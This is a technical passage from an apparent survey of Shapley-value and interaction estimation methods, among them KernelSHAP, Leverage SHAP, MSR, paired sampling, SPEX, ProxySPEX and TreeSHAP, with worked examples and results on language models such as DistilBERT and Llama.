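The three-feature game shows why this works. All six coalitions in the sum have the same weight, 1/6. With β = (6, 4, 2), the predictions for {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are too high by 4, 4, 2, 4, 6 and 6. The errors for the coalitions that contain feature 1 add up to 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, and the totals for features 2 and 3 are also 14. Raising one coefficient and lowering another by the same small amount therefore increases the squared error in some coalitions by as much as it reduces it in others, so no such change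 improves the fit.

The constraint is the completeness axiom. Imposing it amounts to giving the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which matches the value of w(s) at s = 0 and s = n. Some implementations use a very large finite weight instead, which Fumagalli and colleagues describe as numerically unstable. Fumagalli and colleagues use the constraint to eliminate one unknown, so the estimates always have the sum the axiom requires.

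Since the full sum has 2^n − 2 terms, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to w and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to them, subject to the same constraint. Let z be the vector with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each absent one. The solution multiplies the inverse of a matrix, the sample average of zzᵀ, by a vector, the sample average of z × [f(S) − f(∅)]. Because both averages come from the same random sample, their errors interact and the result may be biased, though it is still consistent.

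In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived an unbiased version of KernelSHAP by replacing the sampled matrix with its exact expected value, which doesn't depend on the model. On four tabular datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. The original's bias was negligible.

The case where f is additive, meaning it has no interactions, helps explain this. The original KernelSHAP then fits f exactly from any sample of coalitions that determines all the β_i. The unbiased version uses the exact matrix with a sampled vector that doesn't match it, so its estimates still vary from sample to sample.

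Covert and Lee also provide a stopping rule. KernelSHAP's variance is roughly proportional to 1/m, so a user can estimate it from several smaller runs and stop when the largest standard error is, say, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. This relative target is usually more relevant than a fixed error of 0.1.

### Choosing which coalitions to query

Sampling in proportion to leverage scores, which come from the theory of regression, is more principled than sampling in proportion to w, though the latter is a reasonable guess. The leverage score of a data point measures how strongly the fitted value there depends on the point's own observation. It lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the fit must pass through the point. The scores of all points sum to the number of free parameters. Sampling in proportion to them makes the sample unlikely to miss information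 that no other point supplies.

Computing leverage scores for 2^n − 2 coalitions would normally be hopeless. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a closed form. Once the constraint has removed one unknown, the row of the regression for a coalition of size s is √w(s) × (z − s/n), where s/n is subtracted from every entry. Its squared length is w(s) × s(n − s)/n. The rest of the calculation only multiplies this by n, so the leverage score is:

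w(s) × s(n − s) = 1/C(n,s)

The scores of all coalitions of one size therefore sum to 1, whatever the size. Leverage SHAP draws a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1, then a random coalition of that size, and reweights the regression to correct for the difference from w. A third choice, halfway between this and KernelSHAP's, comes from Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. For 100 features, the three compare as follows:

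| Sampling rule | Probability of size s proportional to | Size 1 | Size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1/[s(n − s)] | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Intermediate | 1/√[s(n − s)] | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Musco and Witter prove that on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) queries, which is nearly linear in n, are enough for Leverage SHAP. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the regression, summed over all coalitions, is then at most 1 + ε times its minimum. The ε therefore describes the error of the regression, not the error of the Shapley values. The minimum, reached when β equals the true Shapley values, is the error that remains because an additive surrogate cannot reproduce interactions.

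The squared error of the Shapley estimates, summed over features, is n times the excess over this minimum. The guarantee is therefore strong for nearly additive models and weak for models with large interactions. In the three-feature game the minimum is about 20.7, so even ε = 0.1 allows a total squared error of 6.2, or a typical error of 1.4 per feature, when the Shapley values are 6, 4 and 2.

Musco and Witter express the same dependence with γ, the ratio of the variation that the additive fit misses to the variation it captures. The game has γ = 7.75. On four tabular datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40, so real tree models can be much easier than the game. When they constructed functions with larger γ, the errors of Leverage SHAP and two versions of KernelSHAP rose.

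KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Leverage SHAP appeared, but Chen, Seshadri and colleagues have since proved one. In the worst case, their bound for KernelSHAP's sampling rule is larger than the one for leverage scores by a factor of about log n, but for some models it is smaller by a factor of up to n/log n. No method was best overall in their experiments. Musco and Witter, however, found that Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on average, though part of that gap may come from differences in how the two programs avoid sampling the same coalition twice.

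### Using every query for every feature

A regression is not the only way to make each query count for all n features. The Shapley formula can be rearranged so that it compares coalitions of equal size:

φ_i = (1/n) × [ f(all features) − f(∅) + Σ (mean of f over size-s coalitions with i − mean of f over size-s coalitions without i) over s = 1, …, n − 1 ]

For feature 1 of the game, the difference is 2 − 0 at size 1 and 4 − 0 at size 2, so φ_1 = (12 + 2 + 4)/3 = 6. Every coalition appears in the formula for every feature, on the "with" side for its members and on the "without" side for the others.

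The resulting estimator is called MSR, for maximum sample reuse. Suppose a sampling rule chooses size s with probability q_s. A query of a coalition S of that size then adds f(S)/(q_s s) to the running total of each member and subtracts f(S)/(q_s (n − s)) from the total of each absent feature. Averaging over the queries and adding [f(all features) − f(∅)]/n gives an unbiased estimate. Unbiased KernelSHAP reduces to the same calculation, although its derivation starts from the regression. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) takes a related approach, estimating the "with" and "without" parts separately.

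The drawback of MSR is that it averages whole values of f, whereas permutation sampling averages differences between neighbouring coalitions. If f is 100 for every coalition, all Shapley values are zero. Permutation sampling then returns exactly zero, but MSR adds and subtracts large numbers that cancel only on average. In the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues, permutation sampling was at least as accurate as MSR on all eight models, even though it uses each query for only two features.

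Subtracting a constant from f before averaging reduces this noise without changing the Shapley values. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that for the intermediate sampling rule in the table, the best constant is the mean of f under that rule. Its algorithm estimates this mean from the same queries it uses for the Shapley values. It stores only a few running averages per feature, so its memory grows linearly with n, whereas a standard regression needs an n × n matrix.

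Adalina needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) queries to keep the total error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The total error is the square root of the sum of all features' squared errors. The bound assumes that the size of f has a fixed limit. Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately and added up the n failure probabilities, which introduced a factor of log n. Li and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the length of the whole error vector at once.

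*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that permutation sampling needs at most (2n/ε²) ln(2n/δ) orders to achieve the same total error when f lies between 0 and 1. With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 16.4 million queries. Adalina's bound, with its constants filled in, is about 3.2 million. If the algorithm subtracts a fixed 1/2 instead of estimating the mean, the bound falls to about 300,000. That version may not be more accurate in practice, but its proof is simpler because it doesn't have to account for an estimated mean.

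Adalina has a better worst case, but it is not necessarily the best choice for a typical model. Li and colleagues tested it on tree models with up to 3,072 features and found that a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size could estimate Shapley values significantly more accurately. A model's output often rises or falls steadily as more features are kept, and subtracting a single constant cannot remove that trend.

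### Querying coalitions in complementary pairs

All these estimators can use paired sampling, which means querying each sampled coalition S together with its complement S^c. Covert and Lee proposed it for KernelSHAP, where it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets. In Musco and Witter's tests of Leverage SHAP, pairing cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

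Fumagalli and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about the regression. If a surrogate's error at S has odd part o and even part e, the error is e + o at S and e − o at S^c, and the two squares sum to 2o² + 2e². Minimising the total squared error therefore splits into one problem for the odd part of f and another for the even part. The even part has no effect on Shapley values, so with pairing it no longer affects the estimates. The theorem requires S and S^c to have equal weights, as they do in KernelSHAP, and the family of surrogates to split into odd and even parts in the same way.

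A paired fit of odd order k therefore gives the same Shapley values as one of order k + 1. For example, ordinary KernelSHAP with paired samples fits only single features but still accounts for all pairwise interactions. If a model has 100 features and no interactions among three or more of them, it can have 4,950 pairwise terms, but its odd part has only 100 unknown coefficients. As few as 100 suitable pairs, or 200 queries, determine its Shapley values exactly.

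In permutation sampling, pairing means following each order with its reverse. The reversed order passes through the complements of the original coalitions, so averaging their estimates is the same as sampling the odd part of f. In the three-feature game, estimates from two independent orders have variances of 10, 10 and 4 for the three features, while estimates from an order and its reverse have a variance of 2 for each.

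With pairing, m queries provide only m/2 independent rows for the regression. If the even part of f is small, the second query in each pair adds little information. For example, let f(S) be the share of features kept, minus 1/2. The value at S^c is always −f(S), so querying it adds no information. For unbiased KernelSHAP, pairing doubles the mean squared error on this function at a given number of queries.

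Covert and Lee's proof that pairing lowers variance in the unbiased version covers only the sampled vector, before multiplication by the matrix turns it into Shapley values. They nevertheless concluded that pairing lowers the variance of every estimate, whatever the model. Li and colleagues give the exact condition under which pairing helps that family of estimators. It is sure to help if the product f(S) × f(S^c) is positive on average, which is always true of a model whose output is a probability. Part of that benefit comes from cancelling the mean of f, which Adalina removes anyway. In Fumagalli and colleagues' tests with 10,000 queries, paired regression was always more accurate than unpaired, so pairing is a sensible default for regression estimators.

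### What no estimator can guarantee

Computing exact Shapley values for a black box requires all 2^n queries, but a single coalition can have a tiny weight in the Shapley formula. For example, if f is 1 for one particular coalition of 50 out of 100 features and 0 everywhere else, the Shapley value of each member is about 2 × 10^−31, so missing that coalition causes a negligible error.

It matters a lot if the goal is a small relative error. Musco and Witter point out that estimating the values within any constant factor requires distinguishing this f from one that is 0 everywhere. A black-box algorithm may have to query nearly every coalition to do so. The problem is still hard when the model's internals are known. If f is given as a logical circuit, the task becomes deciding whether the circuit can ever output anything but 0, which is NP-complete.

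Hardness results for particular kinds of model, such as those of Marzouk and colleagues for neural networks and for conditional averaging over a dataset, mostly concern exact values. In both cases f(S) is quick to compute because it takes one run of the network or one pass through the data. Permutation sampling therefore estimates the Shapley values to within a fixed error ε in polynomial time, as long as the output is bounded. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the number of queries grows as 1/ε² and exact values can require an exponentially small ε. If f(S) is itself hard to compute, as it can be when the features have a complicated joint distribution, even a few queries may take a long time.

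## Finding the few interactions that matter with sparse Fourier methods

The regressions above fit one number per feature, so interactions act as noise that only more queries can reduce. If a small number of Fourier coefficients account for most of f, it may be better to use the queries to find those coefficients. The conversion formulas then give Shapley values, Banzhaf values or interaction indices without further queries.

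The difficulty is knowing which coefficients to look for. With 100 features, there are about 79 million groups of up to five, far too many for a regression with one unknown per group. Listing every group is still feasible when inputs are short and the order is low. In that case, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting a penalised regression to all the parity functions, as the Harmonica algorithm does.

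Two methods find the important interactions without listing every possible one. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) designs its masks so that simple algebra can recover the large Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX queries random masks and fits decision trees to the outputs.

### Sorting coefficients into buckets

Take a function of four features with only two non-zero coefficients, F({1,3}) = 5 and F({2}) = −3. An algorithm that knows neither of them can start with two queries. With no features kept, both parity functions equal 1, so f(∅) = 5 − 3 = 2. Keeping only feature 1 flips the sign of the first coefficient, so f({1}) = −5 − 3 = −8. Half the sum and half the difference of these outputs are:

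[f(∅) + f({1})]/2 = −3

[f(∅) − f({1})]/2 = 5

The first number is the sum of F(T) over all groups without feature 1, and the second is the sum over all groups with it. Each sum is called a bucket, and the two queries have split the 16 coefficients into two buckets of eight. Only one coefficient in each bucket is non-zero, so the bucket's value equals that coefficient. The algorithm still has to find which of the eight groups the coefficient belongs to.

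For larger inputs, SPEX draws b random coalitions and queries the model on all 2^b combinations of them. Each combination keeps the features that appear in an odd number of its coalitions. A small Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs then gives 2^b buckets. Two coefficients share a bucket if, for each of the b coalitions, the numbers of features their groups share with it are both even or both odd. For any two different groups, this happens with probability 1/2^b.

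With 100 features and b = 8, each of the 256 buckets is the sum of about 5 × 10^27 coefficients. This is harmless if nearly all of them are close to zero. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bucket.

### Identifying a group from sign changes

To find out which group a bucket's large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with some features switched, so that kept features become absent and absent ones become kept. Switching a set of features changes the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of them, and otherwise has no effect. In the example, switching features 2, 3 and 4 one at a time gives:

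| Feature switched | Outputs | Bucket without feature 1 | Bucket with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f(∅) = 2, f({1}) = −8 | −3 | 5 |
| 2 | f({2}) = 8, f({1,2}) = −2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | f({3}) = −8, f({1,3}) = 2 | −3 | −5 |
| 4 | f({4}) = 2, f({1,4}) = −8 | −3 | 5 |

The bucket without feature 1 changes sign only when feature 2 is switched, so its coefficient belongs to {2}. The bucket with feature 1 changes sign only when feature 3 is switched, so its coefficient belongs to {1,3}. Eight of the 16 possible queries were therefore enough to determine the whole function.

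The Shapley values are (0, 6, 0, 0). The group {1,3} has the largest coefficient but contributes nothing because its size is even. OddSHAP therefore keeps only the odd-sized groups from a ProxySPEX search.

Switching one feature at a time would take 100 repetitions for 100 features, but switching many together takes far fewer. If every large coefficient belonged to a single feature, seven repetitions would be enough. We can number the features from 1 to 100 in binary, which takes seven digits. The first repetition switches every feature whose first digit is 1, the second switches every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. A coefficient changes sign only in the repetitions where its feature's digit is 1, so the pattern of sign changes gives the feature's number.

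Groups of several features need a more elaborate design because their members' effects on the sign can cancel. SPEX takes its switches from BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes that add check digits to a message so that a receiver can correct up to t wrong digits.

SPEX treats a group of features as a message of n digits, with a 1 for each feature in the group and a 0 for every other feature. The sign changes supply the check digits. The message is unknown, so SPEX gives the decoder n zeros in its place. If the group has three features, three of those zeros are wrong, and the decoder identifies the features by correcting them.

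Misread sign changes also count as wrong digits. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder finds the group if the group's size plus the number of misread signs is at most t. They set t = 5, so the guarantee allows up to three misread signs for a pair and none for a group of five.

The number of switches is roughly t × log2(n), which comes to 40 for 100 features. Singling out one of 79 million groups requires at least 27 yes-or-no answers, so 40 is not excessive. The bucket provides another eight answers, which SPEX uses to reject any decoded group that does not belong in that bucket. *The Query Channel* (2026) likewise treats a masked model as a communication channel, and applies this view to estimators such as KernelSHAP.

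On a real model, the small coefficients in a bucket mean that dividing its value after a switch by its value before no longer gives exactly 1 or −1. A ratio of −0.1 is much weaker evidence of a sign change than −0.9. SPEX therefore tries several likely combinations of signs, reversing the least certain ones first, until the decoder succeeds.

### Subtracting what has been found

Some buckets contain more than one large coefficient. If the example had used feature 4 instead of feature 1 to form the buckets, both coefficients would be in the same bucket, with a total of 5 − 3 = 2. Switching feature 3 changes this total to −8. With a lone coefficient, the total would have stayed at 2 or become −2, so the bucket must contain at least two.

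Suppose SPEX has already found F({2}) = −3 from a different set of buckets. Subtracting this coefficient leaves 5 before the switch and −5 after it. This is the pattern of a single coefficient, so SPEX can now decode it.

SPEX forms its buckets in C = 3 independent ways. With 100 large coefficients and 256 buckets, about 97% of the large coefficients are alone in a bucket in at least one of the three sets. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the matching bucket in all three sets, which may leave another coefficient alone. It repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. This is a form of message passing, a family of algorithms that exchange estimates between observations and unknowns.

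The approximate number of queries is:

C × 2^b × t × log2(n) = 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500

The exact number for 100 features is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. BCH codes come in fixed lengths, and each set of buckets also needs its queries without any switch. For 1,000 features, ten times as many, the number is 43,008, only 37% more. At one second per query, the 100-feature input would take nearly nine hours, but SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so a user can run the queries in parallel.

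Reducing b to 4 cuts the number to 1,968 for 100 features. But each set then has only 16 buckets, so large coefficients collide much more often.

### What SPEX found in language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews as positive or negative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about three billion parameters, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks.

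They compared SPEX with SHAP, Banzhaf values and LIME, a method that fits a sparse linear surrogate with extra weight on masks close to the original input. They also ran interaction indices when the input was short enough. The table gives the average R² on masks that the methods had not seen, for a selection of input lengths:

| Task and input length | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best interaction index |
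|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
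| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On short inputs, SPEX is about as faithful as the best index that lists every group of features. Its advantage is that it still runs on long inputs. Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to about 20% over single-feature methods. Across all the input-length ranges from 64 features up, the gain in R² varies from 0.04 to 0.24, depending heavily on the task.

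These experiments also measured sparsity by counting the coefficients SPEX found, which averaged 370 in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest. In reviews of 128 words or more, it found fewer coefficients than there were words. Kang and colleagues also report these counts as a share of all possible coefficients, about 10^−302 for the longest reviews. That share is uninformative because any list short enough to store is a tiny fraction of the 2^n possible coefficients.

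R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71 as the reviews got longer, so the falling count doesn't show that longer reviews have simpler explanations. The coefficients that SPEX missed in the longest reviews account for over a quarter of the variation. That missing part could come from a few groups of more than five words or from thousands of small coefficients. Still, about 80 coefficients can predict most of the variation in DistilBERT's output on reviews of over a thousand words.

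HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top interactions matched these labels better than the top interactions from third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, and SPEX used fewer queries. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the labels only identify a set of sentences, whereas SPEX reports interactions. A match therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them in the way the interaction suggests.

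A debugging example tests this more directly. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model should have agreed that "You should not pull the lever", but it answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction that combined those two occurrences with "pulling" and "lever".

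In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed this up by changing the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence that "trolley" alone was not the cause, but weaker evidence for a four-way interaction, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked too.

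Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also failed on this problem, with 11.8% accuracy, but for different reasons. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched and might strain something. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though physical strain is another reason not to pull the lever.

### Using hierarchy to save queries

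SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small groups, but it assumes nothing about how those groups relate to each other. Butler and colleagues found that the groups tend to be hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

To measure this, they ran SPEX on samples from a film-review task and an image-caption task until R² exceeded 0.9. They then took the k groups with the largest coefficients. A direct subset of a group is the group with one member removed. For each group, they computed the share of its direct subsets that are also among the k, and the direct subset rate is the average of these shares.

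Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The empty group scores 1 by convention. {1} and {2} each score 1, because their only direct subset, ∅, is on the list. {1,3} scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The direct subset rate is the average of these scores, 7/8. In both of Butler and colleagues' tasks, the rate was above 80% for every k they tried.

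Single features inflate this rate. Their only direct subset is the empty group, whose coefficient is the mean output and is usually large, so they score 1 whether or not the larger groups are hierarchical. If the 100 largest coefficients belonged to the empty group, 79 single features and 20 pairs of other features, the rate would be 80% even though the pairs showed no hierarchy. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list. It fell somewhat as k grew but remained high, though single features inflate it in the same way. The success of an algorithm that relies on hierarchy is therefore more convincing evidence of hierarchy than either measure.

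ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree grows greedily, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the error. If {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} all have large coefficients, splitting on feature 1 reduces the error immediately, and so does splitting next on feature 2 and then on feature 3. The tree therefore finds the three-way interaction without examining every triple.

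The four-feature function above lacks a hierarchy because features 1 and 3 have a joint effect but no separate ones. Adding or removing either one alone doesn't change the average output, so splitting on it doesn't reduce the error. A tree would have to split on one of them by luck before splitting on the other became useful, which is unlikely with hundreds of features.

ProxySPEX takes these steps:

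1. Query f on α × n × log2(n) random masks, where α is between 2 and 8 and each mask keeps every feature with probability 1/2.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate ensemble on masks held out from its fitting, chooses the depth, the number of trees and the learning rate.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients with the recursion described earlier.
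4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to preserve R² on the reviews and captions.
5. Refit these coefficients by regression on the same queries if doing so lowers the cross-validation error.

For 100 features, the first step takes about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at b = 8. The formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, but Butler and colleagues use it only as a rule of thumb and have no proof that it gives enough queries for a language model.

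### How well ProxySPEX works

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero. They used four tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| Image captions (MS-COCO) | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

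CLIP is a model that scores how well an image and a text match. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters, but its appendix lists the three-billion-parameter model.

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but LASSO stopped, because a linear surrogate cannot represent interactions. SPEX could compete with LASSO only at the larger budgets. It needs a full set of buckets and switches before it can identify any group, whereas trees can use any number of random masks.

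On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same R². Fitting the trees takes time, so the saving in total running time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. The tenfold saving in queries was measured on these two small models, which do not generate text. ProxySPEX would save more time on a model with slower queries.

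Butler and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal would change the model's output most. The features that ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence on the output than LASSO's. This test is useful because it measures how the chosen features affect the model itself. It also tests a different kind of mask, one that leaves nearly all the features in place.

The features can also be parts of the model itself. In one case study, Butler and colleagues used the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features. Attention heads combine information from different positions in a text. The researchers switched off random subsets of these heads and measured the model's accuracy on American history questions. The 5,000 queries took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

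They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. The resulting models were more accurate than those based on LASSO or on the best of 5,000 random subsets, and some were more accurate than the full model. The test set had only 111 questions, though, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of over four percentage points. In the surrogates, heads in early layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

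In the other case study, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, and f was how confidently a network trained on a subset of them classified one test image. Each query therefore required training a network, but Butler and colleagues used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, which corresponds to an α of only 0.38. ProxySPEX found groups of near-duplicate images with overlapping effects, and groups of images from different classes that together helped define the boundary between those classes. The evidence for these interactions is a set of example images, which look plausible but don't show how often the interactions are right.

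### Where the searches fail

SPEX works only if the large coefficients stand out from everything else in their buckets. If the coefficients it misses account for 30% of the variance of f, each of 256 buckets contains about 0.12% of that variance as interference. A coefficient that explains much less than this is hard to detect. If thousands of coefficients shared the variance evenly, SPEX could not reliably detect any of them.

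Random noise in the queries has the same effect. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²/2^b to each bucket. Doubling the number of buckets halves both kinds of interference but also doubles the number of queries.

The proof for the decoder covers one bucket at a time. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work, and report that the sparse transform they based it on failed on all their problems until they modified it. At t = 5, the guarantee also excludes groups of more than five features. They chose this value because most large coefficients belong to groups of fewer than five.

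ProxySPEX fails when there is sparsity without hierarchy. Butler and colleagues tested it on a synthetic function with ten coefficients, each for a random group of five features, and no large coefficients for any subsets of those groups. The trees performed poorly, for the same reason as in the four-feature example. In principle, this function is easy for SPEX because it has so few coefficients and no noise.

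A user can't know in advance which structure a model has, but can detect most failures by measuring R² on fresh masks. The Shapley values can still be poor even when R² is high. Neither surrogate has to match f when all or none of the features are kept, so its Shapley values need not sum to f(all features) − f(no features).

More queries may not remove the error either, because the trees' exact Shapley values approach the model's only if trees can represent f. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, identify this as a weakness of ProxySPEX. They also argue that converting the trees to Fourier coefficients forces ProxySPEX to discard so many coefficients that it loses accuracy. By the bound given earlier, 5,000 trees of depth 5 can have up to about five million coefficients.

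ProxySHAP computes interactions directly from the trees. In the paper that introduced it, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX in a benchmark of 54 datasets. Most of the datasets are tables, and the only language task used DistilBERT on reviews of 14 tokens. The benchmark therefore doesn't show which method is better for a language model with a long prompt.

There is little evidence on larger language models. The main tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used DistilBERT and Llama models with at most eight billion parameters, plus one prompt for GPT-4o mini. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, also found that only a small fraction of interactions were large and most were close to zero. It recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to extend such measurements to long inputs. Its finding supports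 the sparsity assumption, but the accuracy of either search on a much larger model is still unknown.

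## Correcting a cheap surrogate so that its errors vanish

ProxySPEX explains one input by querying f on some coalitions, fitting a surrogate f̂ to the outputs, and returning the surrogate's exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP does the same with an additive surrogate. The procedure works with any surrogate whose Shapley values are quick to compute. Trees and polynomials can fit f more closely than an additive function can, but their Shapley values may remain wrong no matter how many queries the user makes. Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 keep the flexible surrogates and remove this error.

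### How TreeSHAP explains a tree

Each split in a tree fitted to masks tests whether one feature is kept. A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every feature that the path to the leaf requires and none that the path excludes. Suppose a leaf has value v, and its path requires a features and excludes b others. Features off the path don't affect whether a coalition reaches the leaf, so only the order in which the a + b features on the path arrive matters.

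A required feature earns v if it arrives after all the other required features and before all the forbidden ones. A forbidden feature earns −v if it arrives after all the required features and before the other forbidden ones. Multiplying by the probabilities of these orders gives each feature's share of the leaf:

required feature: v × (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)!

forbidden feature: −v × a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)!

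By linearity, adding up the shares over all leaves and all trees gives the Shapley values of the whole ensemble. The three-feature game is a tree with four leaves:

| Leaf value | Requires | Forbids | Share of 1 | Share of 2 | Share of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

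*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses this path-by-path view and extends it to other rules, including the Banzhaf value.

The original TreeSHAP algorithm, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), computes Shapley values for a different f. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The algorithm tracks the proportion of coalitions reaching each leaf, separately for each coalition size, because the Shapley weights depend on size.

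TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to T × L × D² for T trees of depth D with at most L leaves each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the running time of the direct calculation as proportional to T × L × n × 2^n for n features. For 100 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each and 30 features, TreeSHAP takes about 80,000 steps and the direct calculation takes about 10^14. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) used polynomial arithmetic to compute the same values in linear time.

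TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which fills in absent features from reference rows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated. A surrogate fitted to masks needs the interventional version, with the empty mask as its only reference row, because an absent feature always leads down the same branch of a split. If the training data contained each of the game's eight coalitions once, the original version would set f(∅) to the mean output of 2.75 instead of 0, and the Shapley values would sum to 9.25 instead of 12.

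### An error that more queries cannot remove

TreeSHAP computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, but these may differ from the Shapley values of f. In the three-feature game, the additive surrogate that best fits all eight coalitions with equal weights gives 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 6, 4 and 2. The fit already uses every coalition, so more queries can't remove this error. Fumagalli and colleagues call it misspecification bias, and it arises when f is not among the functions the surrogate can represent.

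Deep enough trees can represent any f, but in practice users limit the depth and number of trees to prevent overfitting. The fitted ensemble then misses part of f, so its Shapley values leave out whatever that part contributes.

KernelSHAP's surrogate is also additive and fits the game badly, but it returns exactly 6, 4 and 2 once the regression includes all the coalitions. This is due to the regression's weights and its completeness constraint. A surrogate can therefore differ from f and still have the right Shapley values, provided that its errors cancel in each Shapley value. One way to achieve this is to choose a regression that makes them cancel. Another, which works for any surrogate, is to estimate what the errors contribute to the Shapley values and add it back.

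### Adding the Shapley values of the residual

By linearity, the Shapley values of f are the Shapley values of f̂ plus those of the residual f − f̂. RegressionMSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, computes the Shapley values of f̂ exactly and estimates those of the residual from sampled coalitions with MSR, which uses every query for every feature.

Suppose a surrogate matches the three-feature game except for the joint effect of features 1 and 2, where it has a(12) = 3 instead of 4. The surrogate's Shapley values are (5.5, 3.5, 2). The residual is 1 for the coalitions {1,2} and {1,2,3} and 0 for the rest, so its Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding the two gives (6, 4, 2), the game's exact Shapley values.

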